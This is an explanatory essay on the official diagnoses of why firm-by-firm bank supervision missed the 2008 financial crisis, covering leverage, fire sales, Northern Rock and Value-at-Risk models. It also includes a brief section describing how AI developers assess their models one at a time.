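# Official diagnoses of why firm-by-firm bank supervision missed the 2008 crisis, and which failures recur when AI is assessed model by model

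## The crisis, how banks were supervised, and the three inquiries

The global financial crisis of 2007 to 2009 began with losses on American home loans and led governments in the United States and Europe to rescue some of their largest banks with public money. Supervisors had examined those banks for years, one at a time, checking that each followed the rules and held enough of its own funds to cover likely losses. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to explain the crisis, concluded in 2011 that US regulators often went on rating banks as safe and sound until shortly before they collapsed. A British and a European inquiry had already reported on why supervision missed the danger. The three inquiries' findings matter again because AI developers now judge the risks of their products in a similar way, one model at a time.

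### Capital, leverage and maturity transformation

A bank funds its assets, mostly loans and securities, mainly with money borrowed from depositors, bondholders and other banks. The rest is its owners' money, called capital, which absorbs losses first. Suppose a bank has €100 of assets, €95 of debts and €5 of capital. If it loses €3 on its loans, the owners bear the loss and the bank can still repay the €95. A loss of more than €5 would make it insolvent.

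Leverage is a firm's assets divided by its own capital, so it is 20 in this example. High leverage raises the owners' return in good years but reduces the loss the bank can survive. Losses also increase leverage. If a loss leaves the same bank with €97 of assets and €2 of capital, its leverage rises to nearly 49, and to get back to 20 it must either raise €2.85 of new capital or sell €57 of assets. Before the crisis, many financial institutions had leverage above 30 and some as high as 60, according to the European report of February 2009 by de Larosière, Balcerowicz and colleagues. At 60, a 1.7% fall in the value of a firm's assets uses up all its capital.

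A bank also borrows for short periods and lends for long ones. Depositors can take their money out today, while the household that borrowed it to buy a house repays over 25 years. This is called maturity transformation, and it lets people keep their savings within reach while others take out long loans. But no bank could repay all its creditors if they all demanded their money as soon as they were entitled to it. Banks guard against this by limiting the mismatch and arranging standby credit from other banks, with the central bank as lender of last resort. A bank can therefore fail for lack of cash while its loans still look good. Northern Rock, a British mortgage lender, failed this way in 2007, when the markets that funded it closed.

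In the decades before the crisis, a growing share of this short borrowing and long lending moved outside the regulated banks, into what people now call shadow banking. The FSA's *The Turner Review* (2009), the British inquiry, describes several forms. Banks set up separate companies, such as structured investment vehicles (SIVs), which sold short-term notes to buy long-term securities. Investment banks funded their holdings with repos, which are loans against securities, often overnight. The value of outstanding repos tripled between 2001 and 2007. In the United States, mutual funds held long-term credit while promising investors that they could withdraw their money on demand.

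### How American mortgages reached banks around the world

The lead-up to the crisis began with low interest rates. China, Japan and the oil exporters ran large surpluses, and China in particular put much of its surplus into government bonds, which pushed rates down. In 1990 an investor could earn more than 3% above inflation on a risk-free British or American government bond. In the five years before the crisis report, the return was below 2%, and at times 1%. De Larosière and colleagues put more weight on loose monetary policy, above all in the United States, though they thought the two explanations complemented each other. Low rates led investors to seek anything that looked nearly as safe as a government bond and paid a little more.

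Mortgage securities met that demand. A lender made a few thousand home loans and sold them as a pool to a separate company. The company paid for the loans by selling securities to investors, who then received the households' monthly payments. It divided these securities into slices, or tranches. When households defaulted, the bottom slice lost money first, then the one above it, and the top slice lost money only if defaults were very high. Credit rating agencies, the private firms that grade debt, gave the top slice AAA, the grade they gave to the safest ordinary bonds. The lower slices were harder to sell, so banks pooled them with others and sliced the new pool to make collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), whose top slice could also be graded AAA. Some banks then did the same with slices of CDOs.

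Lenders who knew they would sell a loan had little reason to care whether the borrower could repay, and lending standards in the United States fell sharply between 2005 and 2007. Subprime lending, or lending to people with poor credit records, grew from $180 billion in 2001 to $625 billion in 2005. Over roughly the same years, annual issues of US mortgage securities not backed by a government-sponsored agency rose from about $100 billion to $773 billion.

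The original argument for securitisation was sensible. A regional American bank that kept its own mortgages would suffer whenever its region did, and its losses would then cut lending there and deepen the slump. If it sold the loans to pension funds and insurers across the world, no single bank would carry the whole risk. But other banks' trading desks bought the securities, and some German banks were big buyers. Selling banks kept part of the risk through credit derivatives, contracts that pay out when a borrower defaults, and many holders pledged the securities as collateral for short-term loans. The SIVs were off their sponsors' balance sheets, yet the sponsors had promised them cash in an emergency or felt bound to help them to protect their own reputations. As Turner pointed out in the FSA's review, the great majority of the losses fell on highly leveraged banks and firms that behaved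 like banks.

### What supervisors checked before 2008

Regulation is the set of rules for financial firms, and supervision is the work of making sure that firms follow them. Microprudential supervision aims to keep each firm sound. Macroprudential supervision aims to limit distress in the financial system as a whole. It addresses systemic risk, the risk that the whole system stops working because firms share the same exposures or pass their troubles on to one another. Before 2008, supervisors around the world concentrated on individual firms.

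Supervisors worked from rules that came largely from the Basel Committee, a body of central bankers and supervisors that writes minimum standards for banks. Its first accord, Basel I, adopted in 1988, required banks to hold loss-absorbing funds, or capital, equal to at least 8% of their assets after weighting for risk. A €100 loan to a company counted in full and needed €8 of capital, while a €100 home mortgage counted at half and needed €4. These weights were crude, and a bank could reduce its capital requirement by moving risk off its balance sheet. Basel II drew finer distinctions, using either rating agencies' grades or, at sophisticated banks, the bank's internal models. Such models already set the capital for the trading book, the assets a bank holds to trade at market prices, using a measure called Value-at-Risk. Basel II took effect in the European Union only on 1 January 2008, and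 later still in the United States, so de Larosière and colleagues thought it wrong to blame the new accord in itself, although they wanted a fundamental review of it.

The United States supervised its banks more intensively than Britain did. According to the GAO, the audit office of Congress, US federal regulators set minimum capital and leverage ratios and sent examiners into the banks to check them. At a bank the size of Citibank, one federal agency had more than 30 staff on site at any time, who could follow a procedure down to individual loan files, and two other agencies added their own staff. In Britain, the Financial Services Authority (FSA), which supervised banks, insurers and securities firms from 2001, could review a large bank comprehensively as little as once every three years. Even after the expansion that began in April 2008, it planned on 10 to 20 staff for a major bank, none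 of them permanently on site.

FSA reviews dealt mainly with systems and processes. Supervisors asked whether a bank had the right committees, reporting lines and controls, but seldom challenged the business itself. When a bank proposed someone for a key risk post, the FSA looked for past misconduct and left the bank's board to judge technical skill. Much of the FSA's skilled effort went into agreeing and introducing Basel II, which left too little attention for liquidity (a bank's ability to find cash when it needs it) and for the trading book, which Basel II hardly touched.

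These habits rested on a belief that markets largely correct themselves and that a bank's own managers understand its risks better than any official can. American officials shared it. *Deregulation Redux*, a chapter of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's report, quotes Alan Greenspan saying, as chairman of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, that "no market is ever truly unregulated" because participants police one another out of self-interest. Banks got into trouble in both countries, whether closely or lightly examined, which is some evidence that the number of examiners was not the main problem.

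### From summer 2007 to October 2008

Turner divided the crisis into stages in the FSA's review. Through 2006 and the first half of 2007, more and more American subprime borrowers defaulted, and the lower slices of some mortgage securities lost value. In the summer of 2007, two large hedge funds failed, banks began to charge one another much more for loans, the market for new mortgage securities dried up, and Northern Rock faced a run by its depositors. From that autumn to the early summer of 2008, banks wrote down the securities in their trading books, the market for commercial paper (short-term notes that companies and SIVs sell to raise cash) collapsed, the SIVs came back onto their sponsors' balance sheets, and the US government helped to rescue the investment bank Bear Stearns. By the summer, house prices were falling in Britain and America, and Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two large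 mortgage companies sponsored by the US government, relied increasingly on its support. In September the investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt, which destroyed confidence that major institutions were too big to fail. Rating agencies downgraded AIG, an insurer that had sold many credit derivatives, and its contracts then required it to hand over more collateral, which it could not do without a government rescue. Washington Mutual, Bradford & Bingley and the Icelandic banks collapsed, and lending between banks almost stopped. In October governments put capital into major banks, guaranteed their borrowing and promised that no systemically important bank would fail.

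### The three inquiries

Two of the inquiries began that same month. The Chancellor of the Exchequer, Britain's finance minister, asked Adair Turner, the chairman of the FSA, to review the causes of the crisis and recommend changes in regulation and supervision. Turner published his review in March 2009 and wrote parts of it in the first person. Its evidence is mostly statistics from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the Bank of England and the FSA, along with the FSA's knowledge of its own practice and a comparison of supervision in Britain, the United States, Spain and Canada.

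José Manuel Barroso, president of the European Commission, gave the other mandate to Jacques de Larosière, a former head of the IMF. The group had eight members, including Leszek Balcerowicz, who had led Poland's central bank, and Otmar Issing, who had sat on the board of the European Central Bank. It started in mid-November, held 11 full-day meetings and reported in February 2009. It heard European commissioners, central bankers, the heads of supervisory committees, and representatives of banks, insurers and exchanges, so nearly everyone who gave oral evidence worked in finance or oversaw it. The mandate already included part of the diagnosis, that Europe's country-by-country supervision limited the scope for macroprudential oversight, and called for proposals to strengthen the system. The members backed all the recommendations without necessarily agreeing on every detail.

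Both European reports are partly insiders' accounts. Turner chaired the FSA, the agency he was judging, but took the post only in autumn 2008, after most of the decisions he criticised. Callum McCarthy, a member of de Larosière's group, had chaired the FSA from 2003, through the boom. Turner still called the FSA's focus on individual institutions a failing, and de Larosière and colleagues listed its handling of Northern Rock among the failures of national supervisors. The greater risk is that insiders would not think to ask some questions or hear from some people. The two reports are also not fully independent of each other, because the European group cited a lecture that Turner gave in January 2009 when it discussed how capital rules deepen booms and busts. Both groups also wrote during the crisis. When de Larosière's group reported, banks and insurers had written off more than €1 trillion,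 and nobody yet knew the full losses.

President Obama signed the law creating the American inquiry, the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, on 20 May 2009. Its ten members were private citizens, six chosen by the Democratic leaders of Congress and four by the Republican leaders. Phil Angelides, a Democrat, was chair, and Bill Thomas, a Republican, was vice chair. The law gave the commission 22 subjects to examine, and the publisher's summary in the commission's *The financial crisis inquiry report* lists financial institutions' reliance on numerical models among them. The commissioners could subpoena documents and testimony and had to refer suspected crimes to the attorney general, but Congress did not ask them for policy recommendations. In the commission's *Preface*, they compared their job to that of the board that investigates air accidents.

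The US commissioners had far more evidence than the Europeans. They interviewed more than 700 witnesses, held 19 days of public hearings and reviewed millions of pages of documents, according to *The Financial Crisis Inquiry Report* (FDLP, 2011), a notice from the programme that supplies US government publications to libraries. They also did case studies of ten firms, including Lehman Brothers, AIG and Citigroup. The report appeared on 27 January 2011, more than two years after the worst of the crisis. *Financial crisis panel* (Gura, 2011), a radio story broadcast that day, quoted one commissioner, the business executive John Thompson, describing the result as "a reservoir of facts".

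The commissioners disagreed about how to interpret the facts. Six signed the report and four dissented, along party lines (Risk.net, *FCIC report*). The majority held that the crisis was avoidable and that failures of regulation and supervision had done devastating harm. Keith Hennessey, Douglas Holtz-Eakin and Thomas, the vice chair, wrote a joint dissent stressing a credit bubble that reached well beyond the United States. Peter Wallison wrote another, blaming American housing policy. The dissents take up 126 of the report's 662 pages. The Commission's record of who did what, and when, is therefore stronger evidence than its verdict on causes, which only six of the ten commissioners supported.

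### How developers assess AI risk

Model-by-model assessment means judging AI risk by testing and documenting each AI model separately, before or at its release. A model here is a single trained system that answers a user's question or carries out a task. Companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI assess their models this way.

The developer first runs capability tests. Some are sets of expert questions, for instance on handling dangerous viruses. Others give the model a task, such as breaking into a computer network built for the test, and testers count how often it succeeds. They also try to get round the model's safeguards and look for behaviour such as deception. The developer's own staff do most of this work, though outside organisations and government institutes also test some models.

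The developer reports the test results and its risk judgements for the model in a system card. What it must do about the results depends on its safety framework, a set of published rules that link a model's measured capabilities to required safeguards. Under a typical rule, if the tests indicate that a model could give a person with little training serious help towards a biological weapon, the developer must guard the model's files against theft and block such requests before release. The threshold in such a rule works roughly like a minimum capital ratio, because crossing it brings a duty. However, public authorities set the capital ratio, while the developer writes its own framework and usually decides itself whether a model has crossed the threshold.

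## Why sound individual banks did not make a sound system

Before 2008, supervisors had reason to think that checking banks one at a time would protect everyone, since if no bank fails, none can drag down the others. De Larosière and colleagues describe the traditional approach as trying to prevent contagion and a loss of confidence by keeping individual firms from failing. Some people also took a low number of failures as evidence that the system was safe. In April 2006, the IMF argued that banks had made the financial system more resilient by passing credit risk on to a wider group of investors, and it mentioned fewer bank failures as a sign of this. Turner reprinted the passage in the FSA's review.

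The reasoning leaves out how similar banks are. They hold the same kinds of asset, borrow in the same markets and follow similar rules about when to sell, so a downturn in one market can hurt all of them at once. Each bank then prudently sells assets and holds on to cash, but together these steps push prices down further and leave every bank short of money. Until then, each bank may have passed every test on its own figures.

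### Two aims of supervision

De Larosière and colleagues explained that microprudential supervision keeps individual firms out of trouble to protect their customers, while macroprudential supervision protects the whole economy from "significant losses in real output".

The economic losses from banking stress can be very large. In the FSA's review, Turner cited IMF figures on past recessions. Those that followed stress in the banking system lasted 7.6 quarters on average, counted until output regained its earlier peak, and the lost output added up to 19.8% of GDP. Recessions with no financial crisis before them lasted 3.1 quarters, with lost output equal to 5.4% of GDP. Trouble at the banks may not explain the whole difference, because the same boom may have caused both the bank losses and the depth of the slump.

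The two aims also involve different dangers. A large enough bank can threaten a whole country's system, but de Larosière and colleagues thought the much more important danger worldwide came from many firms being exposed to the same risk. They wanted macroprudential supervisors to watch for shocks that hit many firms together, and for parts of the system where trouble spreads or feeds on itself.

Even for one bank, the two aims can lead to different rules. If a supervisor wants only to make sure that depositors get their money back when one bank fails and the rest of the system is calm, any claim that ranks behind deposits will do as capital. Subordinated debt, which a failed bank repays only after its other debts, protects depositors as well as shareholders' money does. Turner called this the "gone concern" approach. A bank that has to go on lending through a slump needs capital that can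 absorb losses while it stays open, which means mainly shareholders' money and retained profits. International rules before the crisis leaned towards the gone-concern approach. They required capital of 8% of risk-weighted assets, of which as little as 2 percentage points had to be shareholders' money. Turner suggested raising that minimum to 4%, with a further 2% to 3% that banks would build up in booms.

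De Larosière and colleagues pointed out that supervision of individual banks and supervision of the whole financial system need each other. Officials who see that mortgage lending across a country is growing too fast can act only through individual banks, for instance by raising the capital each must hold. An examiner judging whether one bank's mortgages are safe needs to know what is happening to house prices and what other lenders are doing.

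None of this was new in 2008. *The new financial stability architecture in the EU* (Recine and Teixeira, 2009) cites a speech at an international conference of bank supervisors in Basel in September 2000, whose title already referred to "marrying" the microprudential and macroprudential sides. Recine and Teixeira, who both worked on financial stability at the European Central Bank, thought that the crisis came largely from economic conditions, changes in the structure of finance and the weaknesses of particular firms, all reinforcing one another, and that supervisors had not sufficiently accounted for this interaction.

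The European inquiry by de Larosière and colleagues similarly concluded that supervisors concentrated on individual firms and paid too little attention to shocks that hit many firms at once. They added that the same failing elsewhere in the world made the problem greater for Europe. Turner made the strongest claim. He judged that nobody was watching the system as a whole or acting on the risks to it, and that this did far more to cause the crisis than supervisors' mistakes over any one firm.

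### Common exposure, contagion and fire sales

Trouble can become system-wide in several ways. These often occur together, but it helps to distinguish them because a supervisor would have to look in a different place for each.

Banks can have a common exposure without doing business with one another. If twenty banks each put a tenth of their money into American mortgage securities, a fall in American house prices hurts all twenty. An examiner at any one of them sees a modest holding, and only someone who looks at all twenty holdings together can see that the banks have made the same bet.

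Banks can also share a weakness in how they fund themselves. Turner named four British lenders, Northern Rock, Bradford & Bingley, Alliance & Leicester and HBOS, that had come to rely on a steady supply of loans from other banks, on selling their mortgages as fast as they made them, or on both. By 2007 British lenders were funding about 18% of the country's mortgage credit by selling it as securities, and American mutual funds and SIVs were large buyers. When those buyers withdrew, British lending lost a large source of funding.

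In contagion, trouble passes from one firm to another. Most simply, a bank may fail to repay what it owes another bank. Fear can also spread trouble, since depositors who see one bank fail start to worry about similar ones. A bank that is short of cash may also draw on credit lines that other banks have promised it, or stop lending to them, which drains cash from banks that had no problem of their own. Turner described how this happened between mid-September and mid-October 2008. Many banks tried to make themselves safer by lending to one another for shorter periods, so that they could get their money back sooner. But this gave the borrowing banks less time to find the cash to repay, which contributed to the general collapse of liquidity.

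A fire sale lowers the price of the securities being sold, which causes losses for everyone else who holds them, including firms that have never dealt with the seller. De Larosière and colleagues explain how the rules sped this up. Banks had to value their trading books at market prices, so a forced sale by one bank obliged the others to write down similar assets. Banks that were already highly leveraged then had to sell more assets or cut their lending. When rating agencies downgraded CDOs, capital requirements rose for the banks that held them, which gave those banks another reason to sell. Many banks then tried to raise new capital at about the same time, in a falling stock market, and for a number of them a shortage of cash turned into insolvency.

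### A fire sale in numbers

An invented example helps show why the number of sellers matters so much. A bank has assets of 100, debts of 96 and capital of 4, so its leverage is 25. After any loss it returns to 25, because its supervisor, lenders or managers insist on it.

The price of the bank's assets now falls by 1%. This leaves it with assets of 99 and capital of 3, so its leverage rises to 33. With capital of 3 it can hold assets of only 75, so it sells 24 and uses the money to repay debt.

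Suppose that every 100 sold lowers the price by 0.5%, and that sellers receive the price from before the fall. (This assumption favors the banks, since people who sell in a falling market usually get less.) If only this bank sells, its sale of 24 lowers the price by 0.12%, and it loses 0.09 on the 75 it still holds, which leaves it with capital of 2.91. It then sells a little more to bring its leverage back to 25 and ends with capital of about 2.90, so its own selling has cost it very little.

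If twenty identical banks suffer the same 1% fall, each sells 24, as before, but together they sell 480, and the price drops by 2.4%. Each bank loses 1.8 on its remaining 75, so its capital falls to 1.2 and its leverage rises to 61. To return to leverage of 25, each bank can hold only 30, so each has to sell 43.2. The twenty banks sell 864 in total, the price drops by a further 4.32%, and each bank loses about 1.30 on its remaining 30. That is more than its capital, so all twenty banks are insolvent.

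The same arithmetic gives these results for smaller groups, once the selling has stopped:

| Banks selling together | Capital left in each (4 at the start) | Assets left in each (100 at the start) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.90 | 73 |
| 5 | 2.28 | 57 |
| 10 | 1.12 | 28 |
| 15 | 0.30 | 8 |
| 20 | none: insolvent | – |

The case of ten banks is the closest to the diagnosis in the two European reports. All ten end up solvent with leverage of exactly 25, so an examiner looking at any one of them would find nothing wrong. But each has shed nearly three-quarters of its assets, and if those assets were loans to households and companies, the economy would be in serious trouble.

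The shock itself cost each bank only 1, and the other losses came from the selling. If the twenty banks had stayed at leverage of 33 for a time, no one would have sold and each would still have capital of 3. An instruction to return to leverage of 25 is therefore good advice for one bank, which loses about 0.1 by following it, but ruinous when twenty supervisors give it on the same day. This is the reasoning behind capital that banks build up in good times and may use in bad ones. Spain had a version before the crisis, called dynamic provisioning, in which banks added to their reserves while lending was growing and could draw on them in a recession.

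Real banks do not all hold the same assets, and buyers do appear when prices get low enough, so the exact figures apply only to the example. The mechanism requires only that the sellers hold similar assets and all have a reason to sell at the same time. The banks' own risk models left it out because they were built on the assumption that each bank was too small to move the market.

### Rules that set many firms selling at once

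By 2007 many firms had written such reasons into their contracts. SIVs are the clearest case. To win a high credit rating for its senior notes, a SIV often promised investors that it would wind itself up if its assets fell to a set level. For example, a SIV with assets of 100, senior notes of 90 and a trigger at 95 would sell its assets when their value fell to 95 and repay the noteholders, with 5 left over. This was a good safeguard for one SIV in a normal market.

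But the promise that had earned the notes their rating worked only as long as someone else was buying. Many SIVs held similar securities and had similar triggers, so a general fall in prices led several of them to sell at once. This helped cause the losses that the promise should have prevented. The FSA's Turner Review describes how buyers for the securities rapidly disappeared as SIVs reached their limits and rating agencies cut ratings, and how buyers for new notes disappeared too.

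Investors who relied on ratings had a similar effect. A fund might have a rule to hold only bonds rated A or better. If a rating agency downgraded a large group of securities below A, every fund with that rule had to sell them, whatever its managers thought they were worth.

Lenders who took securities as collateral also changed their terms together. If a lender advances 96 against securities worth 100, the difference of 4 is the "haircut", which protects the lender if the price falls. According to IMF figures in Turner's account, the typical haircut on asset-backed securities rose from 3–5% in April 2007 to 50–60% in August 2008. A firm that had borrowed at least 95 against 100 of these securities could now borrow 50 at most. It had to find the other 45 or more, and the obvious way was to sell assets. Sales lowered prices and made them more volatile, which gave lenders reason to raise haircuts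 again.

Many of these arrangements rested on an assumption that Turner called "liquidity through marketability". More and more banks and other firms believed they could safely fund long-term assets with short-term money because they could sell the assets quickly if needed. Turner thought this was true for any one firm outside a crisis, but it stopped being true in mid-2007, when many firms tried to sell at the same time. Regulators had relied on the same idea when they required very little capital against trading books, because they assumed banks could sell those assets quickly.

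Turner did not think that more care by individual firms would solve the problem. He argued that a company acts rationally when it refuses to hold poorly rated bonds, and that it is hard to imagine how many institutions could operate without such rules. He therefore wanted public authorities to offset the combined effect of these rules through capital and liquidity requirements that take account of the whole system.

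### Northern Rock and the case for blaming bad supervision

A simpler explanation for what went wrong is that supervisors did poorly at their ordinary job of watching individual banks. If so, the remedy is better examiners, and the talk of a system-wide view is partly an excuse. Northern Rock is the best evidence for this explanation.

On the evening of Thursday 13 September 2007, the BBC reported that Northern Rock had asked the Bank of England for emergency support. The next day, long queues formed outside some of its branches and its website crashed. The House of Commons Treasury Committee's *Fifth Report*, published in January 2008, called this the first bank run in the United Kingdom since Victorian times. The run ended only after the government guaranteed Northern Rock's deposits, and in February 2008 the government nationalised the bank. The Treasury Committee put most of the blame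 on Northern Rock's directors, for a reckless business model that relied too much on wholesale markets, where banks borrow from other financial firms rather than from savers. It also found that the FSA had "systematically failed in its regulatory duty".

The FSA's own auditors agreed with much of this. Hector Sants, its chief executive, asked them in October 2007 to review how it had supervised Northern Rock, and the FSA published the results in March 2008 in a press release, *UK's Financial Services Authority moves to enhance supervision*. The auditors found four main failings. The supervisory team had not followed up rigorously with the bank's managers on the weakness of its business model as market conditions changed. Line managers at the FSA had not checked the quality of the team's work, too few people were supervising the bank, and the FSA had not made proper use of the information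 it already had.

About eighteen months before the run on Northern Rock, an FSA panel decided that the bank should get the lightest supervision available and lengthened the gap between its major risk reviews from two years to three, according to The CFO's *Risk lessons from the FSA*. Supervisors also failed to keep records of key meetings, according to a trade press report, *FSA admits Northern Rock failures and launches reforms*. These are failures of microprudential supervision by its own standards. Supervisors could have seen without a theory of the financial system that a bank with an unusual way of funding itself should get more attention rather than less.

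Northern Rock was not the only such case. De Larosière and colleagues listed the German bank IKB and the Belgian-Dutch group Fortis among the firms whose national supervisors had fallen short, and thought there were many less well documented examples.

The FSA's board said it was by no means certain that better supervision would have saved Northern Rock, and Sants thought it impossible to judge. The auditors concluded that Northern Rock was an extreme case among the firms they had reviewed and that its treatment did not reflect the FSA's general practice. These conclusions suited the FSA, and its board used the occasion to confirm its support for the existing philosophy of regulation. The auditors worked for the FSA, although they were independent of its supervisors.

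Events in September and October 2008 help to test the auditors' claim. Bradford & Bingley and HBOS ran into the kind of funding problems that had brought down Northern Rock. Either the FSA usually supervised banks much better than it had Northern Rock, as the auditors said, and this was still not enough for these two banks, or the failings at Northern Rock were widespread and the case for blaming bad supervision is stronger than the auditors allowed. A year later, Turner took a position between the two. He accepted that the FSA had fallen short of high professional standards over Northern Rock, but added that even in the many cases where its supervisors had done their work well, they had not pressed hard enough for changes to business models that were too risky for the individual bank, and riskier still when several banks followed them at once.

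The standards were also a problem. *The reform of UK financial regulation* (Hall, 2009) describes a rule, introduced by the Bank of England in 1996, that required large retail banks to be able to survive for five days without borrowing in the wholesale markets. During the crisis, those markets seized up for well over a year. A supervisor could have applied the rule faultlessly and still have passed a bank that had no chance of surviving. Five days is a reasonable period when only one bank is in trouble and lenders will return once it has reassured them, but it is far too short when all lenders withdraw at once.

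Tougher rules for each bank would have helped. Suppose each of the twenty banks in the invented example starts with capital of 8 instead of 4, and so keeps its leverage at 12.5. All twenty then survive the same 1% fall. But because they still sell together, each ends up with capital of about 3.6 and assets of about 44. The higher capital prevents the failures, but a small shock still causes a large fall in lending.

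Good reasons therefore support Turner's claim that the lack of a system-wide view mattered far more than any failure to supervise a single firm. The claim made his own agency's failure over Northern Rock look less important, but it also meant that the FSA shared in a much bigger failure than the one its auditors had described, because neither the FSA nor the Bank of England was watching the whole system.

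Turner's best evidence came from other countries. The FSA's comparison of British and American supervision also covered Spain, which examined its banks closely, and Canada, which used far fewer supervisors for each bank. Yet by March 2009 the crisis had done less harm to banks in both Spain and Canada. Turner thought the explanation might be rules that applied to all the banks in a country. Spain required dynamic provisioning, while Canada limited leverage and required government insurance on any mortgage with a deposit of less than 20%. Only about 2.5% of Canadian mortgages were subprime, against around 20% of new American mortgages at the peak in 2006.

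Four countries are too few to settle the matter, and Turner wrote only that Spain and Canada had suffered less "so far". In 2012 Spain had to borrow from its European partners to rescue several of its banks.

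## Supervisors' reliance on banks' own risk models

Supervising even a single bank requires a sound measure of its risk, and for the trading book, supervisors took this measure largely from the banks. From the end of 1997 at the latest, banks in the Basel Committee's member countries could ask their supervisors for permission to calculate their capital requirements for trading risk with their own statistical models.

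De Larosière and colleagues thought that capital rules had long relied too much on banks' ability to manage risk. They noted that requirements were especially light for proprietary trading, in which a bank trades with its own money, and that the risks there proved much higher than the banks' models had predicted. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission also concluded that financial firms and rating agencies had trusted mathematical models to predict risk and too often let them replace judgement.

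### How Value-at-Risk sets a capital requirement

Value-at-Risk (VaR) is the loss that a position should not exceed over a set period with a set probability. If a bank's ten-day VaR at 99% is £4 million, the bank expects to lose more than £4 million in only one ten-day period out of a hundred. The figure comes from past prices. In the simplest version, the bank measures how much the price usually moves in a day, assumes that future moves will follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), and calculates:

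VaR = value of the position × daily volatility × 2.33 × √(number of days)

Daily volatility is the standard deviation of daily price changes. On a bell curve, only 1% of outcomes lie more than 2.33 standard deviations below the average. The formula uses a square root because good and bad days partly cancel, so a typical ten-day move is about three times a typical daily move.

VaR is a loss threshold and does not measure how large losses beyond it could be. Two positions can both have a VaR of £4 million even if one would lose £5 million in a very bad fortnight and the other £100 million.

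Banks developed the technique in the early 1990s, and it soon became standard in the industry. The Basle Committee's *Overview of the Amendment to the Capital Accord to Incorporate Market Risks* (1996) explains how the technique entered the rules. In 1993 the committee had proposed a standard method of measuring trading risk for every bank. The industry asked to use its own models instead, and the committee agreed, on conditions.

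The Basel Committee's updated *Market Risk Amendment* (2005) requires a bank that uses its own model to calculate its VaR every day, at the 99% confidence level, for price movements over ten trading days, based on at least one year of past prices. The bank's capital for trading risk must be at least the previous day's VaR or the average VaR of the previous 60 business days times a multiplier, whichever is higher. The multiplier is at least 3, and supervisors add up to 1 more if the model does badly in backtesting, which compares its past estimates with the profits and losses that followed.

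Suppose a bank holds £1 billion of a security whose daily volatility over the past year was 0.05%. The one-day VaR is about £1.2 million, the ten-day VaR is about £3.7 million, and the multiplier of 3 brings the capital requirement to about £11 million. If the daily volatility had been 0.5%, the requirement would have been about £110 million. Now the price falls by 10%, and the bank loses £100 million. The requirement based on the calm year covers about a ninth of the loss, while the one based on the volatile year covers all of it, even though the bank holds the same security in both cases.

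### How a calm year lowers the requirement

The same example shows how slowly the requirement responds when conditions change. Suppose the calm year ends and daily volatility jumps from 0.05% to 0.5% and stays there. The bank's model weights the past 250 trading days equally, so at first nearly all its data still come from the calm year.

| Trading days since volatility rose | Capital requirement on the £1 billion position |
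|---|---|
| 0 | £11 million |
| 20 | £16 million |
| 60 | £38 million |
| 120 | £67 million |
| 310 | £110 million |

Backtesting would soon reveal the problem, because the bank would lose more than its one-day VaR on about four days in ten instead of one in a hundred. But the penalty is limited, and raising the multiplier from 3 to 4 at the start would have lifted the requirement only from £11 million to about £15 million.

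The requirement is therefore lowest just before trouble starts and keeps rising for more than a year afterwards, while the bank is losing money and has the least capital to spare. A bank that cannot find the extra capital has to sell assets, and if other banks use similar models and data, they have to sell too. This tendency of a rule to feed booms and deepen busts is called procyclicality. The rule also let supervisors demand a shorter data period when volatility surged, which would make the requirement rise faster during a crisis.

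Low VaR readings also attract more trading, as Turner described in the FSA's review. When volatility is low, VaR is low, so a bank can take larger positions with the same capital. As more banks trade, markets become more liquid and prices steadier, which lowers VaR further. By spring 2007, after years of steady growth and low inflation, VaR measures indicated that risk was low. Turner judged that the system was in fact full of risk, and that systemic risk may be highest when measured risk is lowest.

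From about 2003, many commercial and investment banks increased their assets much faster than their capital, but risk-adjusted measures, including VaR relative to equity, showed no such rise. Supervisors who relied on those measures would have missed the growing danger visible in total assets.

### What Turner found wrong with VaR

The use of short data periods was one of four problems that Turner named, and the easiest to fix, since a bank can use ten years of prices instead of one. De Larosière and colleagues agreed that banks' models used too short a history, and added that the models might pass a test in normal conditions and still be inadequate in exceptional ones.

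More data would not have been enough, because large price moves happen far more often than the bell curve implies, a pattern statisticians call a fat tail. In the example with daily volatility of 0.5%, the bell curve implies that a 10% fall over ten days happens about once in 300 million years. Turner reported that price moves during the crisis were often so large that the models, even with longer data, had given them almost no chance of happening. He wanted banks to add stress tests, which estimate what the bank would lose in an extreme event regardless of the probability the model assigns to it. But he acknowledged that no formula can determine how extreme the event should be.

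Because the models assumed that no bank's trades affected prices, they also left out fire sales. In the earlier example of twenty banks, a VaR model might allow for the initial 1% fall in prices but not for the much larger fall that followed. Turner concluded that regulators should design some of the stress tests themselves, because a single bank has little reason to imagine a shock that hits everyone. The tests should include how other banks are likely to react.

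Turner's last objection was to inferring future risk from past prices at all. A scientist who draws a random sample from a fixed population can work out the odds for the next sample. But prices come from people who change their behaviour, sometimes because of the models that measure it, so past and future prices may not belong to the same population. Turner used the economist Frank Knight's 1921 distinction between risk, where we can calculate the odds, and uncertainty, where we cannot. If markets involve uncertainty in this sense, no system of regulation can guard against everything, and government rescue may sometimes be the only defence left.

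This last objection applies to any forecast based on experience, including a stress test, not just to VaR. It is still a reason for supervisors to require some capital that does not depend on a forecast.

### What the rule-makers already knew in 1996

The Basel Committee had identified most of these problems when it wrote the rule, ten years before they occurred. In its overview, it said that real price movements often have fat tails, that volatility can change abruptly, that models cannot adequately capture exceptional events, and that many models use simplified methods to value complex products. It also warned that a short data period could give a very low measure of risk if it fell in an unusually long stable spell.

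The committee went ahead because a longer data period responds more slowly when markets change, and because its tests suggested that a one-year minimum would do much to reduce differences between banks. It had considered making banks use two data periods but decided that the costs outweighed the benefits. It dealt with the other weaknesses through the multiplier of 3. But tripling the model's estimate can't make up for one that is more than three times too low, and in the example above volatility rose tenfold.

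The most serious omission from the committee's list was banks selling at the same time. A multiplier could not have corrected for this, because the extra losses depend on how many other banks hold the same securities, which no bank can see from its own data.

Supervisors had to approve each model. According to the Basel Committee, they had to be satisfied that the bank's risk system was conceptually sound, that the bank employed enough skilled staff and ran regular stress tests, and that its model had a record of reasonable accuracy. The bank also needed a risk control unit separate from its traders. These conditions are sensible, but most concern the bank's organisation. A record of accuracy is also weak evidence about large losses. If a model is right, the bank should lose more than its one-day VaR on two or three days a year, so a year of good results includes only two or three examples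 of the kind of loss that capital is meant to cover.

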